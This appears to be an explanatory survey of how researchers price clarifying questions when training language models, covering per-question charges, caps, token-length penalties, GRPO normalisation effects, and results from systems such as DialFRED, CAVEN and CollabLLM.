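# Turn costs, question caps and user-effort penalties in training language models to ask clarifying questions

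## Why questions are given a price, and when a question is worth it

A clarifying question is a question a language model asks its user, before acting or answering, to find out what the user wants. A shop assistant who hears "What size is that jacket?" in a room full of jackets will ask which one the customer means. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) describes how language models tend to pick one of the jackets and give its size instead, and links this habit to training for quick answers.

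Developers can discourage the habit of guessing by scoring whole conversations. A question adds nothing to the score in the turn where it appears, but the user's reply can lead to a better answer later, and a dialogue-level reward (a training score computed on the whole conversation) can credit the question with some of that benefit. If the score counts only the final answer, though, it leaves out the user's effort in reading each question, thinking about it and typing a reply. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for each question or limit how many the model may ask. The penalty is hard to set because the model may pester people whose requests were clear if it is too low, and may go back to guessing if it is too high.

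### How a model learns from whole conversations

Training takes far more conversations than people could sit through, so a program plays the user. This user simulator is usually a second language model that knows the hidden intent behind the request and answers questions about it. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the simulator receives an ambiguous query and one of its possible meanings. It passes on only the query and is instructed to answer the assistant's questions without giving the full meaning away. Khebour and Krishnaswamy use a simpler script that looks up the true answer in the data. Both set-ups limit the number of questions in a conversation, but within that limit the simulated user replies at once and never gets impatient, so a penalty on questions has to stand in for a real user's impatience.

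In reinforcement learning, the model holds many such conversations, a program scores each one, and an update makes the choices in the high-scoring conversations more likely. Preference training instead compares pairs of responses. In its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the trainer marks one of two responses to the same prompt as better and adjusts the model to raise the better one's probability relative to the other's. Khebour and Krishnaswamy mention a method, ACT, that builds such pairs from a clarifying question and a direct answer. If a score that includes a penalty for questions decides which response is better, the penalty matters only when it changes the order. When two conversations end in the same correct answer and only one includes a question, any penalty above zero ranks the one without the question higher, so 0.01 has the same effect as 0.2.

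Many recent systems use group-normalised training, or GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and the algorithm grades each attempt against the others. The grade is called the advantage:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ spread of the rewards in the group

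The spread is the standard deviation. Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Older methods also train a second network to predict scores, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes is typically as large as the model itself. GRPO does without this network. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage measures only how an attempt compares with others from the same prompt. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's version runs four complete conversations per request and gives every word the model wrote in a conversation the same advantage, so a useful question and a redundant one in the same conversation get equal credit.

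### The general reward and the break-even rule

Most of the schemes for pricing questions are variations on one formula:

R = S − c × n

Here R is the reward for the conversation, S is the task score (say, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one), n is the number of clarifying questions and c is the penalty for each question. Berant and colleagues use this form and add a penalty for each word of the final answer.

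Suppose the model can either answer at once, with an expected task score of S₀, or ask one question first, with an expected task score of S₁. Answering at once earns S₀ on average. Asking earns S₁ − c. Asking therefore pays only if

S₁ − S₀ > c

that is, only if the expected gain in task score exceeds the charge. Berant and colleagues give the same condition. The charge at which the two options earn the same, c = S₁ − S₀, is the break-even charge.

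Suppose a model answers an ambiguous request correctly 50% of the time if it guesses and 80% of the time if it asks a question first. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, asking raises the expected reward by 0.30 before any penalty for the question. With a penalty of 0.05, asking yields 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, compared with 0.50 for guessing, so a model that maximises its reward will ask. With a penalty of 0.35, asking yields 0.45, so the same model will guess, even though it will be wrong 50% of the time instead of 20%.

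When a request is clear, asking a question gains nothing, because the answer would have been the same without it. Any penalty for asking then makes it the worse option. Without a penalty, asking and answering directly tie, so training favors neither. Whether the model asks then depends on its earlier habits or on some other term in the reward, such as a bonus for seeming engaged.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that take the initiative, gives a more general rule. The value of a question is the expected value of the best course of action available after the answer, minus the value of the best one available now, minus the cost of asking. If no possible answer would change what the assistant believes, is permitted to do or does next, the information has no value and the question is not worth asking, unless asking it has a direct effect as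 a courtesy or a commitment.

Instead of asking, an assistant can guess at one meaning, or it can list several and answer each. Berant and colleagues include the second option, which beats a plain answer when the gain in accuracy exceeds the penalty for the extra words. The gain from asking is measured against the best of these alternatives, so it is small when a list would do nearly as well. Questions can also be useful only in combination. If a first question doesn't improve the model's guess but a second then resolves the ambiguity, the two are worth asking when their total gain exceeds both penalties.

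The rule also assumes that the model can tell an ambiguous request from a clear one, which untrained models do badly. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) train on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables in which 16% of the requests are ambiguous. If the gain on each of those were 0.30, as in the example above, a model that could not tell them apart and asked every time would gain an average of 0.048 per request. With a charge of 0.05, it would do better never to ask. So a charge can be low enough for asking to be worthwhile once a model can tell the requests apart, but too high at the start of training, when it can't.

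Charges from different systems are not comparable until one knows the scale of the task score. Khebour and Krishnaswamy subtract 0.1 per question, but they pay +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, which gives

mean reward = (2 × accuracy − 1) − 0.1 × average number of questions

On this scale, one percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.02, so the penalty for a question equals five points of accuracy. On the more usual 0-to-1 scale, the same penalty would be 0.05. The test bed is a shopping dialogue in which the model must work out which object the user means. When two objects fit, a guess earns zero on average, while a question that identifies the right object earns 0.9 after the penalty.

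They also measured the two simplest policies by prompting an untrained model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) either to answer at once or to ask exactly one question every time. On 960 development episodes, answering at once gave an accuracy of 76.1% and a mean reward of 0.523, while always asking gave 88.1% and 0.662. Always asking scored higher even though 617 of its 960 questions went to requests that needed none, which lowered its mean reward by about 0.06. Its 12-point gain in accuracy added 0.24 to mean reward before the penalty for questions, so answering at once would have scored higher at any penalty above 0.24 per question. A model trained by imitation to ask only when needed, and to keep asking until one object was left, reached a mean reward of 0.925.

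### Charges, caps and the two ways to fail

A question charge is a fixed amount subtracted from a model's reward for each question it asks. Some systems apply it per turn instead, so a model can put four questions in one message and be penalized only once. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (Rajput and Vogelstein, 2026), which trains a coding model to ask about defective specifications, prevents this by having the user simulator count the separate requests for information in every message.

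A token penalty lowers the reward in proportion to the length of the text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Its effect on asking depends on which text it covers. If it covers questions, it discourages long ones more than short ones. Berant and colleagues penalize only the words in the final answer, which discourages listing several meanings and makes asking a question relatively more attractive. An effort penalty depends on how hard a question is for the user to read or answer. Choosing between two options might carry a small penalty, and finding last year's invoice a much larger one.

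A question cap sets a hard limit on the number of questions or turns in a conversation. Khebour and Krishnaswamy combine a cap with their penalty, and the environment rejects every question after the third. A cap alone doesn't penalize questions below it, though a limit on the average number of questions works much like a penalty on each question. The direct way to find out what a given cap, limit or penalty does is a sweep, a series of runs that vary only its strength.

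A badly chosen penalty for asking can make a model over-ask or stop asking even when it needs to. A model over-asks when it asks about a clear request, or asks for something it could have found without the user. The average ask rate isn't enough to distinguish these failures, because a model that asks on 30% of all requests may be asking on the right 30% or the wrong 30%. Researchers therefore report separate ask rates for ambiguous and clear requests, each measured as the share of requests on which the model asks at least one question.

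The same model can ask needless questions and fail to ask necessary ones. With no instruction about the task, Khebour and Krishnaswamy's untrained model asked something in 51.9% of the test episodes that needed no question and asked nothing in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Few of its questions were clarifying questions. Most were offers to put an item in the cart or to help with something else, which still count as questions under a scoring rule that looks for a question mark. Li and colleagues prompted a model to choose between clarifying and answering, and it asked on 33% of ambiguous requests and 41% of clear ones. Rajput and Vogelstein trained two models to ask few questions, one towards an average of zero per task and the other towards 0.25, and both became less accurate than the model they had started from.

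The cost of a question apparently has to be part of a model's training to change its behaviour, because untrained models do not properly weigh a cost stated in the prompt. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) raised the stated cost from 1 to 10 for six models, and none of them adjusted its questioning accordingly. Qwen asked in every episode at every cost. Cosmos asked in 11% or 89% of episodes depending on the prompt's wording, regardless of the stated cost. Berant and colleagues also found that prompted models failed to take stated costs properly into account, even when they reasoned in writing first.

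### What group normalisation does to the charge

The size of a question penalty in the training reward may not match how strongly it discourages the model from asking. The mismatch can be large under GRPO, which divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group.

Suppose a model makes four correct attempts at one request and asks a question first in two of them. At a charge of 0.01, the rewards are 0.99, 0.99, 1 and 1. The mean is 0.995, and each reward differs from it by 0.005, which is also the standard deviation. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1 for the two attempts that asked and +1 for the two that did not. At a charge of 0.20, the differences and the standard deviation are both twenty times larger, so the advantages are the same.

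If every attempt in a group has the same task score S, attempt i receives a reward of S − c × nᵢ, where c is the penalty per question and nᵢ is the number of questions the attempt asked. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes S, and dividing by the spread of the rewards removes c. The result depends only on how many questions the attempt asked compared with the rest of its group, so making the penalty twenty times smaller doesn't change it.

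When the attempts also differ in correctness, the task score accounts for most of the variation in reward, and the size of the penalty for asking matters again. Suppose two of four attempts asked a question and were correct, while the other two guessed, one correctly and one incorrectly.

| Group of four attempts | Charge | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two asked, two did not; all correct | 0.01 | 0.99, 0.99, 1, 1 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
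| Two asked, two did not; all correct | 0.20 | 0.80, 0.80, 1, 1 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| Two asked, both correct; two guessed, one correct | 0.01 | 0.99, 0.99, 1, 0 | +0.57, +0.57, +0.59, −1.73 |
| Two asked, both correct; two guessed, one correct | 0.20 | 0.80, 0.80, 1, 0 | +0.39, +0.39, +0.91, −1.69 |

In the mixed group a charge of 0.01 hardly counts. The lucky guess comes out 0.02 ahead of the attempts that asked, and the wrong guess takes nearly all the blame. At 0.20 the lucky guess leads by about half a point. (The figures use the population standard deviation. Some programs use the sample version, which turns the ±1 into ±0.87 and leaves the argument as it was.)

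Real training mixes both kinds of group, so even a tiny charge can have a larger effect than its size suggests. In the earlier request, accuracy is 0.50 without asking and 0.80 with asking. If two of every four attempts ask, then in 17% of groups all four attempts are right or all four are wrong, and in those groups any charge pushes against asking at full strength. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the advantage of attempts that ask is 0.65 higher than that of the others when there is no charge. A charge of 0.01 cuts this gap to 0.30, and a charge of 0.20 cuts it to 0.07. The gap reaches zero at a charge of about 0.25, somewhat below the true break-even charge of 0.30.

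The direct evidence for this cancellation comes from reward terms other than question penalties. In *APR*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive it for a penalty on needless re-checking in mathematical reasoning, in groups where every answer is correct. The coefficient still mattered over a whole training run, however. With a penalty of 0.0002 per token, accuracy improved by 4.0% more and length fell by 4.4% less than with 0.0005.

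In a harsher case, Wang (2026, *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*) gave agents in a text-based household game a small extra reward for predicting what they would see next. Early on, every attempt failed in most groups, so the extra reward supplied most of the differences within a group. Dividing by the spread of rewards then cancelled the coefficient, so values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 produced advantages of similar size, with no trend. In all three runs, success at the game fell to 1% or less. Wang notes that the cancellation holds only while the extra reward dominates the spread. When Wang removed the division and changed nothing else, the agents did as well as those without the extra reward.

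A penalty can also be too strong when a group contains both correct and incorrect attempts. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example of six attempts, three of them correct, in which a length penalty lowers the rewards of the correct ones to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The last reward is below the group's mean, so that attempt's advantage drops from 1 to −0.17 and the update makes a correct answer less likely. A penalty on questions could have the same effect on a correct attempt that needed several of them.

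The obvious fix is to leave out the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) supports this for dense, noisy rewards, where dividing scales tiny differences up to full size. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) are less convinced in *GDPO*. In their tool-use experiments, a model trained without the division learned to make correct calls but never learned the required format. They prefer to normalise each part of the reward separately and then apply the weights. Under this method, the size of a question penalty cancels out in every group, and only the weight applied afterwards sets its strength. Liu, Dong and colleagues also warn that weights often fail to work as intended when one goal is much easier than the other. This matters for question penalties because not asking is a very easy goal for a model.

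Chang and colleagues chose a different algorithm, DAPO, which discards every group whose attempts are all correct or all wrong. That restores the meaning of the coefficient, but it also keeps clear requests that the model always gets right out of the update, so no penalty, however high, can directly teach the model to skip needless questions on those requests.

A penalty far below break-even also doesn't guarantee that a model keeps asking questions. Khebour and Krishnaswamy trained the same model with GRPO five times, using different random seeds and a question penalty of 0.1. In one run, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training episodes, and by the end it answered after a single question in 84% of the episodes that needed two or more. When two objects were still possible, another question would have been worth ten times the penalty.

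## Fixed prices per question: a student bot and household robots

Penalizing a model for asking questions predates today's large language models. In *Learning Through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) trained a small neural network to answer questions about films. Before answering, the network could ask its teacher one question, but it was penalized for asking.

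### A student and its teacher's patience

The teacher is a program that asks questions, such as which film Tom Hanks starred in, and the student looks for the answer in a list of facts from a film database. Each of nine tasks adds a different obstacle. The teacher's question may contain misspelt words that the student has never seen, the student may be unable to pick out the relevant fact, or the fact may be missing from its list. Depending on the task, the student can ask what the teacher means, whether a particular fact is relevant, or what the answer is. If it asks for the answer, the teacher gives it, moves on to other subjects and later repeats the question, so the student has to remember the answer.

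The student first decides whether to ask and then gives its answer. With c as the cost of asking, it earns:

| | Asked a question | Did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 1 − c | 1 |
| Final answer wrong | −1 − c | −1 |

Li and colleagues tried several values of c, the penalty per question, and describe it as the teacher's patience. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, as in Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping task, so a question breaks even when c is twice the gain in accuracy. The values range from 0 to 2, which covers every penalty at which asking could be worthwhile, because at c = 2 a question breaks even only if it turns a certain error into a certain success.

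They trained three kinds of student. The good student has all the relevant facts and sees no misspellings. The poor student meets the task's obstacle every time, and the medium student meets it half the time.

Li and colleagues report the sweep for two tasks. In the first, the student can check its reading of a misspelt question. The good student does not need to ask, because it already understands the question. In the second, the facts about the correct film are missing and the student can ask for the answer. Even the good student asks when the penalty for asking is low. In both tasks, the poor student always asks at a low penalty and asks less as the penalty rises. Good students stop asking first, while medium and poor students continue at higher penalties because they gain more from asking. As students ask less, accuracy falls for the poor and medium students and holds up better for the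 good one.

Separate supervised experiments, in which the student either always or never asks, show roughly where the thresholds lie. The last column below is twice the difference between the two accuracies.

| Obstacle and question | Accuracy without asking | Accuracy with asking | Break-even charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt question; student asks for a paraphrase | 75.4% | 88.9% | 0.27 |
| Misspelt question; student checks its own reading | 74.2% | 80.7% | 0.13 |
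| Student asks which fact is relevant | 88.3% | 98.5% | 0.20 |
| Fact linking question and answer missing; student asks for the answer | 33.9% | 88.4% | 1.09 |
| All facts about the answer missing; student asks for the answer | under 1% | 88.5% | about 1.75 |

A penalty of 0.5 per question would end questioning in the first three rows and have no effect on it in the last two. A penalty tuned on one of these tasks could easily be wrong for another.

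The value of a question also depends on how the student learned. When students could not ask for a paraphrase, one that had always asked during training answered only 64.0% of the misspelt questions, compared with 75.4% for one that had never asked. If the first student is used as the baseline, asking a question appears to be worth 0.50 instead of 0.27. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, Li and colleagues avoid this problem by training one network to answer after asking a question and another to answer without asking.

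They also trained the answering networks alone for eight passes through the data before training the decision to ask, and found that this worked better. This order makes sense because a student that cannot yet use the teacher's reply gains nothing from asking and would learn not to ask. Unlike GRPO, their algorithm does not divide by the spread of rewards, so the size of the charge for asking keeps its full effect.

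Crowd workers replaced the teacher in two tasks. Asking raised accuracy from 71.2% to 77.4% in one and from 30.8% to 79.7% in the other. These runs did not penalize questions, and nobody measured how much the workers minded answering. Li and colleagues tested many penalty sizes but did not link any of them to real users.

### A flat charge for a household robot

Asking questions can save an instruction-following robot time as well as help it avoid mistakes. In *DialFRED*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022) built a simulated household where a robot receives orders such as "open the microwave". A questioner network decides whether to ask a question and which one, and a performer network moves the robot. The questioner can ask where an object is, what it looks like or which way to turn, and a program with access to the simulator replies.

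The questioner's reward is 1.0 for a completed task, minus 0.01 for each step, 0.05 for each question and 0.1 for each question that the program cannot answer. An answerable question therefore pays for itself only if

increase in the probability of success + 0.01 × steps saved > 0.05

To be worth asking, a question must raise the chance of success by more than five percentage points, save more than five steps, or achieve a mix of the two that adds up to more than five. Gaining three points and saving two steps would exactly offset the penalty for asking.

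Gao and colleagues set these amounts by hand. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the questioner on 53,000 questions and answers from crowd workers. The workers also judged whether each question was necessary, but not how much trouble it was to answer.

When the trained questioner could ask every five steps, it asked 0.71 questions per task, close to the 0.66 in the human data, and the robot completed 33.6% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms. With a questioner that could ask only at the start, the robot completed 32.7% of tasks with 0.37 questions per task. The additional questions therefore raised the success rate by about 2.6 percentage points each. This was roughly half the penalty for asking, so shorter routes would have had to make up the rest. Giving the robot every available answer at the start, 3.24 on average, produced a success rate of 32.0%, so more information did not help.

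In one further run, Gao and colleagues cut the penalty per question to 0.002 and let the questioner ask after every step. It asked 21.39 questions per task. Success rose from 33.6% to 34.7% in unfamiliar rooms, and from 47.8% to 51.9% in the rooms where it had trained. In the training rooms, each extra question raised success by about 0.2 percentage points, which increased the average reward by almost exactly as much as the penalty reduced it. Under the original penalty, the extra questions would have subtracted 1.03 per task, more than the reward for completing it.

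The run changed both the penalty per question and how often questions could be asked, so the penalty does not explain the whole increase. It probably explains most of it, because at the original penalty, doubling the chances to ask from one every ten steps to one every five only doubled the number of questions, from 0.36 to 0.71. Having five times as many chances is unlikely to have produced a thirtyfold rise.

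Another variant also reduced the number of questions by letting the questioner ask only when the performer's two most likely actions had similar probabilities. It asked 0.31 questions per task, and the robot still completed 33.0% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms.

The questioner also responded to the value of answers. When the program withheld half its replies about locations and the penalty per question stayed the same, the share of location questions fell from 65% to 47%, and the share about directions rose from 21% to 38%.

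### Prices that rise with the number of questions

A fixed penalty per question penalizes the tenth question no more than the first, although a person's patience presumably runs down. *CAVEN* (Liu, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses a penalty that rises with each question. Its simulated robot searches a building for the source of a sound that may stop at any time. The robot in an earlier paper, *AVLEN* (2022), could ask for help only a limited number of times, much like the customer-service agents that developers later capped.

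CAVEN's robot can request an instruction outright, or it can predict its own route and ask whether that is right. The simulated helper answers "yes", or "no" followed by an instruction. For the k-th outright request, the charge is

charge(k) = k × (0.6 − e^(−ν)) ÷ ν, if k < K

charge(k) = 0.6 − e^(−k), if k ≥ K

Here K is the request budget and ν is the number of steps for which the robot follows an instruction. With ν = 4 and K = 3, the penalties for the first five requests are 0.15, 0.29, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.59. The penalty rises linearly, jumps when the budget runs out and then levels off just below 0.6.

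Liu and colleagues want the robot to ask for help only when necessary and to keep the number of instructions down. The bend in the penalty curve makes the budget a soft limit, since early requests carry a small penalty and later ones carry a large penalty but are still allowed. But because the curve flattens, the penalty for the tenth request is hardly larger than for the fourth.

The penalties for requests are also small compared with the other rewards. The robot earns 10 for stopping near the source and 1 for moving towards it, so one more move towards it outweighs even the highest penalty on the curve. A further penalty discourages requests in quick succession. It is 0.5 one step after a request and 0.25 two steps after, and it drops to zero after a set number of steps.

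A question about the robot's own route incurs the rising charge only if the answer is "no". Liu and colleagues tested this choice by varying the charge on correct questions, those answered "yes", using sounds that the robot had not heard in training. Success was 32.1% when correct questions carried the same charge as wrong ones, 36.5% when they carried half the charge and 42.0% when they carried none. They explain that a larger gap between the two charges gives the robot a stronger incentive to predict its route accurately. The comparison doesn't include the number of questions, so some of the gain may come from asking more often. A correct question may also be unnecessary, if the robot would have taken that route anyway.

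The trained robot learned to match its requests to its uncertainty. It mostly asked for instructions when it had little confidence in its estimate of the sound's location, and checked its own route when it had moderate confidence. A fixed rule that made the robot ask for help whenever its two best moves were nearly tied had a success rate of 33.3%, compared with 42.0% for the learned policy. When Liu and colleagues raised the limit on requests from one to five, success rose and then gradually levelled off. They set the constants in the penalty by hand and had no data on how much effort a human helper would spend.

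A simpler rising penalty exempts the first few questions and is the same for each one after that. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues use this in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) with a robot that must fetch a particular object, such as one of several cups in a room. A small language model that also processes images controls the robot and can ask yes-or-no questions about the object's appearance, size or location.

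Before training, a second language model, Llama 3, receives a full description of the room and the target. It lists the best sequences of questions for identifying the object, and training rewards the robot accordingly:

- 10 for completing the task and 2.5 for each intermediate goal, such as picking up the right cup
- a total of 1 for useful questions, divided equally among the number the task requires
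- −0.05 for each question beyond the budget
- −0.01 for every step

If a task requires three questions, each useful question earns 0.33, up to three. A useless question within the budget earns nothing and incurs only the 0.01 step penalty. The budget normally equals the minimum number of questions, and a question beyond it incurs a total penalty of 0.06. Since success earns 10, an excess question needs to raise the chance of success by only 0.6 percentage points to offset its penalty, compared with five points in DialFRED.

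With such a mild penalty, the robot asked 2.6 times the minimum number of questions in unfamiliar scenes and completed 89.8% of the tasks. A model trained to imitate scripted examples asked 1.5 times the minimum and completed 48.2%.

The bonus for useful questions probably mattered more than the penalty. When Ramrakhya and colleagues rewarded only progress towards the correct object, the robot asked 3.8 times the minimum number of questions and succeeded 34.9% of the time. Choosing an object at random and carrying it with a perfect planner would have succeeded 37.3% of the time. When they rewarded only final success and kept the small penalty per step, the robot asked no questions and never succeeded.

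They also trained separate models with budgets set at the minimum number of questions and at one, two and four above it. With larger budgets, the models succeeded more often but also asked more questions relative to the minimum. They motivate the experiment by arguing that some users would accept more questions in return for better results, but no users took part. The experiment varied only the number of questions allowed without penalty, while the penalty for exceeding the budget stayed at 0.05. Training a model for every level of patience is expensive, which is one attraction of stating the penalty in the prompt of a single model, as Google's steerable policy does.

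### Different prices for different questions

"Is it this one?" takes less effort to answer than "How do I get there?", and gives less away. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask When It Pays*, assign each type of question its own weight. They use the weights to evaluate robots that search for a particular object among similar ones, and not to train them. If the robot stops close enough to the target, its score is

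score = e^(−sum of the weights of all questions asked)

If it fails, the score is zero. Each question multiplies the score of a successful search by a fixed fraction:

| Question about | Weight | Score multiplied by | Relative rise in success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the target | 0.182 | 0.83 | 20% |
| Room or region | 0.162 | 0.85 | 18% |
| Direction or route | 0.240 | 0.79 | 27% |
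| Whether a visible object is the target | 0.103 | 0.90 | 11% |

Because of the multiplication, the success rate needed to justify a question depends on how often the robot already succeeds. A robot that succeeds 20% of the time needs to reach 25.4% to justify a question about the route. One that succeeds 60% of the time needs to reach 76%, and one that already succeeds more than 79% of the time cannot improve enough to justify asking. Questions in failed searches carry no penalty, whereas the student in the 2016 experiments lost reward for asking even when its answer was wrong.

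Zhao and colleagues derived the weights from 18,385 existing navigation texts, including route descriptions, dialogues and descriptions of objects. A small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, marked the clues in each text and rated their importance and how much they would narrow the search. The researchers averaged these ratings by question type and rescaled them. The most informative type carries the largest penalty because the score is meant to show how well a robot navigates without help. The weights are therefore based on data about the value of the information, not the burden on the person who provides it. Zhao and colleagues fixed the weights before the evaluation, applied them to every robot and did not try other values.

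They ran four existing navigation systems twice, once with unrestricted questions and once with instructions that included the relative prices and the remaining question budget. With those instructions, one system, GTA, went from 8.25 questions per search to 3.44. Its success rate barely changed, from 26.7% to 26.0%, while its weighted score rose from 6.4 to 15.9. Another, COIN, stopped asking about routes, and its success rate fell from 18.6% to 13.0%. Because the instructions introduced the prices and the budget together, the drop in questions does not show that the models weighed the prices.

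Zhao and colleagues' own system, TANDEM, succeeded in 35.3% of searches with an average of 3.57 questions, and in 20.0% without any. Its weighted score with questions was 21.4. Without questions there is nothing to discount, so the formula should give 20.0, but the reported score is 14.2. The gap matches the penalty for one appearance question and one region question, perhaps because the version without questions receives a full description of the target at the start. Without that penalty, asking questions would raise the success rate by 15 points but the weighted score by only 1.4, and slightly higher weights would make asking lower the score.

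## CollabLLM: charging for the length of the conversation

*COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to work with users on documents, code and mathematics problems, with a penalty on the length of the conversation. A length penalty requires only a token count, whereas a penalty per question requires a rule for deciding what counts as a question. The length penalty also applies to drafts and answers. Because drafts are usually much longer than questions, the model can incur a smaller penalty by asking a question than by writing a draft.

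### Scoring a reply by the turns that follow

The language model GPT-4o-mini plays the user, who has a definite goal, such as a particular article or program, but opens with a vague request to save effort. After the assistant replies, the simulation continues the conversation for up to two more turns. It does this three times for each reply, since the conversation can go differently each time, and averages the scores. Wu and colleagues call this average the multiturn-aware reward. Each simulated conversation scores

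R = task score + interactivity score − min(λ × tokens, 1)

The task score is similarity to the original article for documents (measured by BLEU, which counts shared word sequences), test results for code, and correctness of the final answer for mathematics. A language model judge assigns the interactivity score, from 0 to 1. The last term, the token penalty, is the number of tokens the user reads and writes multiplied by λ, the penalty per token, and capped at 1.

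CollabLLM simulates the turns that follow a reply because a clarifying question contains no answer to score. In one example, a user wants a Python function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately writes one that also removes common words, without checking whether the user wants that. CollabLLM first asks about the choice of tool, error handling and installation, and the code it eventually writes passes every test. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the untrained model's reply. If the task score covers only these first replies, both get zero, because the untrained model's code is wrong and CollabLLM hasn't written any yet. With two simulated turns added, CollabLLM's reply scores much higher.

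GPT-4o wrote the assistant's replies in the first training conversations. Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in several ways. The version trained with online DPO did best on most measures. In online DPO, the model keeps producing new replies during training and learns from pairs of replies ranked by reward.

### What the penalty amounts to

Wu and colleagues set λ at 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for code and mathematics. They chose the lower value for documents because document lengths vary widely, and a higher one would easily push the penalty to its ceiling of 1, where it stops increasing with the length of the conversation.

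At 0.0005 per token, a 60-token exchange, such as a 40-token question and a 20-token reply, incurs a penalty of 0.03, equivalent to three percentage points of accuracy in mathematics. The penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens. At 0.0001 per token, the same exchange incurs a penalty of 0.006, and the penalty stops growing at 10,000 tokens.

In the tests, the untrained model wrote an average of 3,400 tokens per mathematics conversation and the trained model wrote 2,370, both above the 2,000-token ceiling. However, the penalty uses a different count from the tests. The test count includes only the assistant's text, through the end of the conversation, while the training count also includes the user's text but stops two turns after the reply being scored.

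The training conversations lasted about five turns. If the test conversations were similar, the untrained model wrote about 680 tokens per turn in mathematics. Its opening reply and the two simulated turns would then total about 2,000 tokens, and every later reply would start from a longer history. In a typical conversation of that length, neither another question nor another page of working would add to the penalty. Code conversations were shorter, at 1,590 tokens before training and 1,310 after, so the penalty probably still increased with length there.

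### How a length penalty can reward asking

Suppose a user wants a program that takes 500 tokens to write. If the assistant writes it at once and gets it wrong, the user needs perhaps 50 tokens to explain the problem and the assistant needs another 500 to fix it. The total is 1,050 tokens, for a penalty of 0.525 at a λ of 0.0005. If the assistant first uses 60 tokens to ask a question and then gets the program right, the total is 560 tokens and the penalty is 0.28. Asking lowers the penalty by 0.245, before counting any difference in the task score.

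If the program would have been right anyway, the question adds 0.03. Asking therefore saves tokens on average whenever the chance of having to rewrite the program exceeds 60 ÷ 550, or about 11%. A fixed charge per question always raises the amount by which a question must improve the task score to be worth asking. A token charge can lower that requirement below zero, so a question can be worth asking even if it doesn't improve the final answer.

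The penalty favours guessing when the answer is a single phrase, because correcting a wrong guess then takes fewer tokens than asking a 60-token question. The same λ can therefore encourage questions before a long report and discourage them before a one-line reply, regardless of how ambiguous the two requests are.

The interactivity score also encourages questions. The judge's instructions give the top mark, 3 out of 3, to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", and the lowest to one that asks few. On a scale from 0 to 1, each step between marks is worth 0.5. At a λ of 0.0005, that offsets the length penalty on 1,000 tokens, or more than sixteen 60-token exchanges, and at 0.0001 it offsets the penalty on 5,000 tokens. The judge marks the conversation as a whole, so the model can't gain this increase again with every question. But a needless question is penalized only for its length,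 and it may even raise the mark.

The training data also suggest that the length of a single question seldom decided which reply was marked as better. The replies that Wu and colleagues marked as better outscored those they marked as worse by an average of 0.32 in mathematics, 0.29 in code and 0.07 in documents. In all three cases, the gap was about ten times the penalty for a 60-token exchange.

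### What the trained model did

The comparison below includes the untrained model with a prompt that told it to ask clarifying questions and keep the user's effort low.

| Task | Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Same model, prompted to ask | CollabLLM (online DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| | Tokens | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |
| | Interactivity (0–100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |
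| Code | Pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| | Tokens | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,310 |
| | Interactivity (0–100) | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Mathematics | Accuracy | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| | Tokens | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |
| | Interactivity (0–100) | 44 | 46 | 60 |

Interactivity rose most, which is unsurprising because it was part of the training reward. Task performance improved less. The four-point gain in mathematics over the prompted model amounts to eight of the 200 test problems. Conversations became shorter on all three tasks, which fits the argument that a few questions can replace a long, wrong draft, but these figures don't include the number of questions.

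Wu and colleagues measured how often the model asks questions on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. They used the model they had trained on code, with no further training. It asked a question on 52.84% of the ambiguous items, compared with 16.26% for the untrained model. It answered 72.32% of the clear items directly, compared with 90.40% for the untrained model, so the ask rate on clear items rose from about 10% to about 28%.

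Whether that is a good trade depends on how many requests are ambiguous. The rate of asking rose about twice as much on ambiguous items as on clear ones, so most of the additional questions are needless if clear requests outnumber ambiguous ones by more than two to one. CollabLLM scored 55.1 on macro F1, which also accounts for how many of the model's questions were warranted. The untrained model scored 53.3, and GPT-4o, which asked questions on only 15% of the ambiguous items, scored 56.6.

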